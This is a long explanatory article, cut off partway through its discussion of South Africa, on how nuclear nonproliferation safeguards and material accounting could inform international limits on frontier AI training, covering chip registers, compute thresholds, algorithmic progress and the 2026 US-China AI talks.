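# Nuclear nonproliferation frameworks applied to frontier AI: undeclared compute, misuse of permitted training, and withdrawal

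## Three ways to break a nuclear agreement and their AI counterparts

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and trade controls that governments use to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Several researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI models. Under most of these proposals, states would agree to limit or supervise the training of such models, and inspectors would track the specialized chips that training requires, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. As of December 2026, governments had agreed on no binding international limit on AI training, so arguments for and against the comparison rely on nuclear history, draft agreements and laboratory tests of verification methods.

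A state can break a nuclear agreement by building a secret facility, misusing a facility that inspectors already visit, or leaving the treaty and proceeding openly. Each of these has a counterpart in an agreement on AI, and a tool that works well against one may do nothing against the others.

### How the nuclear regime works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspection. In return, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear-armed members commit to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons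 has held up fairly well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only four states that have developed them outside the treaty since it opened, and one of those, North Korea, had been a member before it left.

Such a promise is hard to check because the peaceful and military uses of the technology overlap. The US Department of Energy notes in a booklet on safeguards that some of the material used for civilian purposes such as electricity and cancer treatment, and the plants that produce and process it, can also be used to make weapons. A hall of enrichment centrifuges is not in itself illegal, so inspectors have to check how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and in what form, and whether the records account for all of it.

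That work falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA describes its safeguards as technical measures for independently verifying that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. A state first declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the plant's layout against the drawings, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect in good time if a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, has gone missing.

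The IAEA concentrates on material, and much less on bomb designs, because the material is hard to get and easy to detect. Similar reasoning recurs in the AI debate. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the device is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) adds that enrichment and reprocessing need large installations or produce detectable emissions, whereas a state can design weapons in small laboratories.

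The standard comprehensive safeguards agreement gives inspectors few means of finding nuclear material that a state has not reported. An Additional Protocol, which a state may add, gives them more information and access to more places. Of the 182 states with a comprehensive agreement in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. For 75 of these, the agency drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material that the state had declared. A 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, still lists 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation.

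The distinction between declared and undeclared material matters in practice. Before the 1990s, the IAEA focused on declared facilities and, by Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and the discovery pushed governments to strengthen the system. Baker knows of no major failure by the strengthened system. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because the system has faced only a few known attempts at serious violation and there may be programs that nobody has discovered.

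### Hidden facilities, misuse and open withdrawal

People who design reactors have had to write down the ways of cheating rather systematically, since some designs make cheating easier than others. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, a manual for assessing new reactor types, lists four strategies open to the state that controls the plant:

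- It can secretly divert material from declared stocks.
- It can secretly misuse a declared facility. The manual's example is a state that irradiates undeclared uranium in a power reactor, takes it out before inspectors notice, and processes it at a hidden site.
- It can use its declared material and facilities openly, no longer caring whether anyone detects it.
- It can leave the declared plants alone and build secret ones, possibly copies of them.

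Diversion and misuse both happen at sites that inspectors already visit, and inspectors use the same measurements and cameras to guard against both. Grouping them leaves three routes: undeclared facilities, misuse or diversion at declared facilities, and open use. A state that chooses open use has reason to announce its exit from the treaty first, and it may claim that the exit is lawful because the NPT contains a withdrawal clause. "Open withdrawal" is therefore a convenient name for this route, whether or not other states accept the exit as valid.

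These routes call for different defenses. To find undeclared facilities, a regime must be able to search a whole country or at least learn where to look, and Baker reports that the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies for this. Detecting misuse requires careful measurement at known sites. Searching and measuring help little against open withdrawal, because the state conceals nothing. The defense then depends on breakout time, which is the time the state still needs to reach the prohibited capability, and on whether other governments can use that time to respond. The IAEA's broader conclusion addresses the first two routes but gives no assurance that the state will remain a member. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), it means that the agency has found no sign of diversion, misuse, or undeclared material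 and activities.

Some real cases combine these routes. The reactor example above begins with misuse at a declared plant and ends in a hidden one. North Korea moved from concealment to withdrawal. Inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in the 1990s, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces its later departure from the treaty to that discovery. Detection on one route can push a state onto another, so an agreement needs a plan for withdrawal as well as inspectors.

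The Generation IV manual scores each route on technical difficulty, cost, time, the quality of the material obtained, the probability of detection, and the inspection effort required. It does not estimate how likely a state is to try. The analysis usually ends at a state's first weapon, which the manual treats as a fundamental threshold. AI has no event that everyone would recognize as equivalent to a first bomb. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to choose an endpoint, and most drafts use a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a training run must be declared, monitored or refused.

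### Training, inference and the case for controlling chips

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Chips pass a batch of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and change each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips, linked so closely that they work as one machine, repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the training process adjusts the weights based on its scores.

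Inference is the running of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to a user's request. A single answer takes a minute fraction of the operations that went into training, though a popular service answers so many requests that the total becomes very large. Training and inference use much the same chips, so a data center that served customers yesterday can train a new model today with little or no physical change. This makes it roughly as ambiguous as an enrichment plant, because an inspector who finds the chips still does not know what they are for.

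Chips are easier to control than models because training is a physical process. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts a common objection to an IAEA for AI, that nobody can put a seal on intangible software, as true of trained models, but argues that making one takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a building, a power supply and cooling, and it cannot be sent across a border in a data transfer as weights and algorithms can. Baker similarly limits his analysis to training on industrial-scale, specialized chips because verification looks relatively tractable there. Both the nuclear and AI regimes guard the costly physical step and largely give up on policing knowledge.

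Some proposals also try to guard the knowledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that discussions of AI nonproliferation usually concern chips and export controls, but it would also have governments secure the algorithms and data that leading research organizations hold today. If those organizations neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier, so the delay would be fairly short.

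The argument for controlling chips is weaker in one respect than the argument for controlling fissile material, because the same chips produce more capability each year and nothing comparable happens to plutonium. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI development would continue under a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, even if the ceiling were lower than current practice, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Chips also lack the radiation that helps inspectors find uranium, and manufacturers sell them in very large numbers to ordinary businesses.

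### The three routes in an AI agreement

With chips in the place of fissile material, the three routes translate as follows.

| Route | Nuclear agreement | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared facilities | A secret enrichment or reprocessing plant | Undeclared compute: chips or data centers that a state leaves out of its declaration |
| Misuse at declared facilities | Secret removal of declared material, or secret production in a declared plant | A prohibited training run on declared chips, or a prohibited use of a permitted run and its model |
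| Open withdrawal | Exit from the treaty, then open weapons work with the material and plants in hand | Exit from the agreement, then open training with the chips and models in hand |

The nuclear analogy fits undeclared facilities best. A hidden data center, like a hidden enrichment plant, is full of equipment that the state had to obtain and must supply with power. Diversion also has an AI counterpart, though it overlaps with undeclared compute. If a state moves chips from a declared data center to a secret one, inspectors could notice either the missing chips at the declared site or the undeclared compute at the secret one.

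Misuse is a broader category for AI than for nuclear technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives two examples of rules a state could break, one requiring that code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data and another that the finished model score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. A state could declare every chip it owns, obtain approval for a run, stay within the permitted amount of computing power, and still break both rules, and counting chips would not reveal it. Baker gives another example, a rule that developers must stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. A run may be legitimate when it starts and reach that level weeks later, possibly without anyone intending it.

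Copying also makes violations harder to detect. Material accountancy is designed to detect diverted plutonium by finding gaps in the declared stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so this method cannot detect theft or diversion by copying.

Open withdrawal looks similar under nuclear and AI agreements because the state keeps what it accumulated while a member in good standing. In the AI case, it may hold a large stock of lawfully acquired chips that it has used every day for commercial work, along with engineers who know how to run them and models already close to the limit.

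### Nonproliferation or arms control?

So far, "nuclear verification" has meant the work of the IAEA, but the term has a second meaning, and people writing about AI tend to conflate the two. Panda and McKeon (2026), who have long experience in nuclear policy, make this criticism in *Trust, but P(verify)*. They write that nonproliferation verification is best understood as verification within a state, which establishes that a civilian nuclear program is civilian. Arms control verification operates between states. The parties have agreed to a limit, such as on nuclear tests or the number of weapons they deploy, and each wants to know whether the other's behavior is consistent with it.

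Arms control verification has no standard form. Panda and McKeon contrast the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, whose inspections were extremely intrusive, with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitoring system works from a distance. According to Baker's history, the United States and the Soviet Union at first watched each other's arsenals by satellite and presumably through spies. Under later treaties they also reported the numbers, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons and checked the reports by inspecting each other's sites, without the IAEA.

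Several AI proposals belong on the nonproliferation side. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases its approach to monitoring computing power on the IAEA's layered system of site visits, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and material accounts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* outlines a scheme in which developers would attest to their total training compute, the type and size of the model, the safety evaluations they had completed, and the limits they had placed on its use. A missed report, a credible complaint, computing patterns that did not match the declared work, or a training run above the agreed threshold would trigger extra scrutiny, similar to the IAEA's special inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names both the nuclear agency and the nonproliferation treaty in its title. Export controls on chips are also a form of nonproliferation,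 in which suppliers withhold the chips and no inspections take place.

Finke's scenario is closer to arms control. He imagines NATO members and China agreeing on a common ceiling for training compute, a numerical limit among rivals, several of whom already have the technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is similar in that its limits would bind the states that lead in AI research, and it treats chip controls as support for such an agreement. Baker falls in between. In one of his examples, a few leading countries agree to require an independent auditor's advance approval for any high-risk training run on their territory. The agreement is between competitors, as in arms control, but the checks apply to civilian industry, as in nonproliferation.

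Any serious agreement between the United States and China would probably take this mixed form. The NPT imposes inspections on states that have given up nuclear weapons and lets five others keep theirs. Both leading AI powers already have much of the capability they would be negotiating over, and neither is likely to accept the restrictions of a non-nuclear-weapon state while the other remains unrestricted. Politically, they would need a reciprocal agreement, like the treaties between Washington and Moscow. But those treaties covered missiles and warheads, whereas the chips covered by an AI limit sit in commercial data centers and spend most of their time on permitted work. The IAEA, by contrast, has decades of practice in telling permitted from prohibited work inside a civilian industry.

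### The US-China talks of 2026

Neither kind of agreement is under negotiation, as far as the public record shows. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI was on the agenda at the last two.

The September summit set up ways for the United States and China to talk about AI but put no limits on training, chips or models. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to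 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and gave it as his reason for not opening up the technology to China. Finke, working from existing trends, assumes a lead of about seven months. Whichever figure is closer, a government that believes it is well ahead will tend to think a shared limit would benefit its rival.

In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. In remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he described the incident channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly, and said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. Exchanging testing methods could be somewhat useful to future inspectors,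 who would need agreed tests to tell a permitted model from a prohibited one, but it would not oblige either side to run the tests or share the results.

The new understanding came out of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In the same interview, he described a narrower rule, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. There is no text to settle which rule the presidents meant, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the agreement in none of the written statements issued after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military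 AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work in practice.

The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, it promised greater cooperation on AI, and Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. In Panda and McKeon's terms, the Shenzhen understanding is arms control without verification. It also concerns the use of AI in war and would not limit what AI systems either country could train.

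Meanwhile, the United States was acting unilaterally on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license, and that they had ordered few of them while China tried to build up its own supply. Like nuclear nonproliferation, these controls deny access to technology, but they lack the bargain that made the NPT acceptable to the states it restricts. China has promised nothing in return for the chips it can still buy, and it has no duty to declare the ones it has. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi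 are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

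## What is counted: fissile material, chips and training compute

The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 contain no numbers. An agreement limiting AI training would need several, because inspectors cannot look for a missing quantity until someone has decided what to count and how much of it matters. The IAEA made those decisions for nuclear material decades ago.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

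The basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Below 20 percent, the uranium needs further enrichment before use in a weapon, and the figure rises to 75 kilograms. These amounts allow for processing losses in a weapons program and differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

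Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is often mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because the agency is chronically short of money, any change is politically charged. The uranium values have not changed since the first glossary in 1980.

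How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days if the state starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from compounds such as oxides, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The agency derived its timeliness goals from these conversion times. Its 2001 glossary sets them at one month for unirradiated material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment, three months for the same material in irradiated fuel, and one year for everything else. Longer intervals may apply in a state where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material. Since a state might convert metal within ten days, an inspection that meets the one-month goal could still come too late.

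To find out whether anything is missing, the plant operator closes a material balance. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, records what arrives and leaves, and measures the stock again at the end. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the gap between the books and the final measurement:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the ending physical inventory. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350. The books show 450 kilograms. If the operator then measures 447, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

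Those 3 kilograms may not be a sign of theft, because in plants that handle loose powders, liquids or gases, which the IAEA calls bulk material, some of the stock clings to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The agency's table of expected uncertainties gives a standard deviation of 0.2 percent for enrichment plants, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and 25 percent for separate waste stores. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium between inventories, 1 percent is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. A state could try to hide a theft inside that error, a method known as "diversion into MUF". Inspectors therefore test the balance statistically. They usually accept a false alarm rate of 5 percent or less, and they plan their sampling for a 90 percent chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20 percent where they accept low assurance.

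The arithmetic is much simpler for material in item form, such as fuel assemblies or sealed containers. Inspectors count and identify the items and check that nobody has tampered with them. MUF should then be zero, and any other result is a problem to investigate.

### Chips as items

AI chips can be counted one by one, and each can carry a serial number. Accounting for the chips in a data center is therefore more like accounting for stored fuel assemblies than for the material in a reprocessing plant, some of which sticks to the pipes. In this respect, AI inspectors would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors.

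The most detailed scheme for counting chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of its chips, giving their location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

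Because chips differ in computing power, the draft counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would compute at the same speed. It rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. This measure ignores memory and most other features of a chip, which Scher and colleagues accept because they think speed matters most. The IAEA similarly measures nuclear material in effective kilograms. It counts plutonium by weight but multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment counts as 4 effective kilograms.

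The register would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could stay where they are without monitoring. Checking whether a state has left any clusters out of its register is a separate problem.

### From chips to training compute

Chip counts measure how much equipment exists, but the proposed limits mostly apply to how developers use it. These limits are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MIRI's draft would require monitoring and advance approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. For further training of models that already existed when the agreement began, the prohibition would start at 10²³.

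The conversion from chips to FLOP is a multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the chip's peak rate in operations per second, and utilization is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 28,900 H100-days, or 29 days on a thousand H100s.

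Estimates of training compute from chip-hours depend somewhat on the assumed utilization. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which 370,000 hours on H100s come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies nearly 50 percent utilization. At 40 percent, the same hours would give 5.3 × 10²³. Precision matters more because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, and calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the times are 18 days and five years. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so developers could not stay under the limit merely by using less precise numbers.

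Measurement error matters less for training compute than in nuclear accounting. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute from chip use or from the model's architecture, within an error of 30 percent. An error that large would make a reprocessing plant impossible to safeguard, but the compute thresholds under discussion differ by factors of ten, and a 30 percent error changes the length of a 29-day run by only about nine days.

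### Where proposals draw the line

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from eight proposals, four of which give a figure. Those four are MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last column of the table below applies the conversion above to a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

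| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Prohibition above | Time to reach the prohibition on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |

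*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also limit computing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak. A speed limit restricts how quickly anyone could exceed the cap on total training compute. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ operations per second would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one running at 10²⁰ would take about four months.

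The European Union has compute thresholds in law, which trigger duties but prohibit nothing. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP may count as general-purpose. The Commission raised this criterion from a proposed 10²² after consultation, and Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not warrant it. A treaty between rivals could hardly leave as much room to dispute its thresholds.

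According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, and the compute used to train such models had been growing about fivefold a year. A prohibition at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped no developer at first, but on that trend the largest runs would have reached it after about a year and a half. MIRI's limit is at least a hundred times lower than the compute used in the largest runs. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models were above even 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025.

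Measurement can't settle the disagreement, because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit FLOP instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### Chips are not used up

A state that puts 8 kilograms of plutonium into a bomb cannot use it in another. Training leaves chips intact, so a thousand H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 29 days until they wear out. The number of chips that counts as a "significant quantity" therefore depends on how long they could go missing before anyone noticed.

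If checks are 90 days apart, about 320 missing H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP between them. With monthly checks, it would take about 960. To tolerate larger losses, inspectors would have to check more often. In nuclear safeguards, the quantity of material and the deadline for detecting its loss come from separate facts about bombs and chemistry, whereas for chips one largely determines the other. By this measure, MIRI's exemption for clusters of 16 H100s is cautious. In 90 days, such a cluster produces about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is enough to evade monitoring but only a twentieth of the prohibited amount.

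Verifying the declared stock to this standard looks feasible; the difficulty lies in the threshold itself. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 H100s, but 320 of them are dummies. An inspector who tests about 720 chips at random has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one dummy, which matches the IAEA's high level of assurance.

### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Skilled designers can make a bomb with less plutonium than beginners need, as the gap between 8 and 4 kilograms suggests, but physics limits how little they can use. AI has no known equivalent minimum. Better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, a trend called algorithmic progress.

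Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The standard one comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analyzed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most authors round to 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, estimates a yearly factor of about 6, and about 9 among the models with the best algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess rose to about 10 when later stages of training were included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

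The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given level of ability. That amount fell by a factor of 60 a year on a weighted average across levels, and the median was 16. The paper's estimate for the next year is about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. This is the right quantity for a treaty because it tracks the compute others need to match what the leaders have already done. But Epoch AI warns that such trend lines rest on a handful of models each, and that the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000 a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

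The table shows how three years at each rate would affect a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The third column gives the compute that would then be enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. The last column gives the time an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need to train that model at 40 percent utilization. Today the cluster would need five years.

| Yearly factor | Reduction after three years | Compute equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s |
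|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 4 | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 216 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 days |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 1,000 | 10²¹ FLOP | 43 hours |
| 20 (MIRI) | 8,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours |

At a factor of 3, a limit left unchanged for three years would permit models that would take 27 times as much compute to train today, and a group with 16 chips could train a model at today's limit in a little over two months. At a factor of 6, the compute required for that model also falls below the monitoring threshold. Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a factor of 3 for algorithms, that would cut the cost of a given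 capability by a factor of nearly 60 after three years.

These projections assume that progress would continue at its previous pace under an agreement, but some evidence suggests it would slow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 by removing them from small models one at a time. Earlier work had put the total gain over that period at 22,000-fold. At small scale, they could account for less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If the benefits of future innovations also grow with compute, a limit on compute would also limit what better algorithms could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes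 an extreme version, in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. It also notes that researchers under a lasting constraint might turn to algorithms that suit small training runs.

That evidence should give a treaty drafter only limited reassurance. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their conclusions about large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is also large by the standards of that research, so developers at the limit would already get most of the benefits of scale. Much recent progress also seems to come from data. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and credits better data more than scale. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities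 with about 3 percent of the training compute. MIRI's draft would let people go on using existing models, including ones trained far above the limit, so plenty of large models would remain available to distill from.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If an inspectorate lowered its compute limit on a fixed schedule, a jump of that size could leave the limit too high.

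MIRI's draft therefore provides for lowering the threshold and restricting the research that erodes it. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. The body would have to revise its threshold perhaps every year, against the interests of companies that had invested in staying just below it, whereas the IAEA has trouble revising a number that barely needs revision. Lower limits also make evasion easier, because smaller clusters are harder to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, and that control through compute would fail entirely if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A compute threshold on its own looks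 workable for a year or two, but after that it depends on rules about research, which are much harder to verify than a count of chips.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

Material accounting is only part of what the IAEA does, and other parts may transfer to AI more easily. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, grouping them by the source of their information: the state itself, the agency's inspections and other field work, or other sources such as news reports and trade data. For each tool, she looked for an equivalent in model development and in compute. She then assessed how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need cooperation between governments, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether that could happen within about a year.

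She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. Independent researchers could build an AI version, covering events such as model releases and chip shipments, without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium. AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' capabilities and risks, and could add compute usage or the results of outside audits, but they would do so only as long as it suited them.

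Krawec rates hardware inventories low. They are modeled on the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all the nuclear material at a facility, which is used in the material balance. Data center operators would submit a confidential list of their chips, processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and none exists. Her rating therefore reflects the state of institutions in 2026 more than the difficulty of counting chips. If the United States and China created such a body, the inventory could become one of the easier tools to use.

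Even then, a list of the hardware on site would supply only the inventory terms of the balance equation. Inspectors would still need independent records of the chips that had arrived and left, and manufacturers, distributors and customs offices hold most of those records.

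## Checking that no chips are left out of the inventory

Inspectors can check whether a state's initial report to the IAEA is correct by measuring everything listed in it. Checking whether the report is complete is harder, because it depends on any material the state has not shown them. The agency faced this problem in South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s and has reached a satisfactory answer only in South Africa.

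### South Africa's operating records

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. Its pilot enrichment plant, which the IAEA had never monitored, had produced highly enriched uranium on and off between 1978 and 1989. The agency wanted to know whether the declared stock was all that the plant had made. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency's team obtained the plant's accounts, operating logs, feed and product registers, and electricity consumption since 1980. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so extra production would probably have shown up in the electricity figures or the running hours. The team checked the records against each other and against the declaration, and analyzed samples of the uranium.

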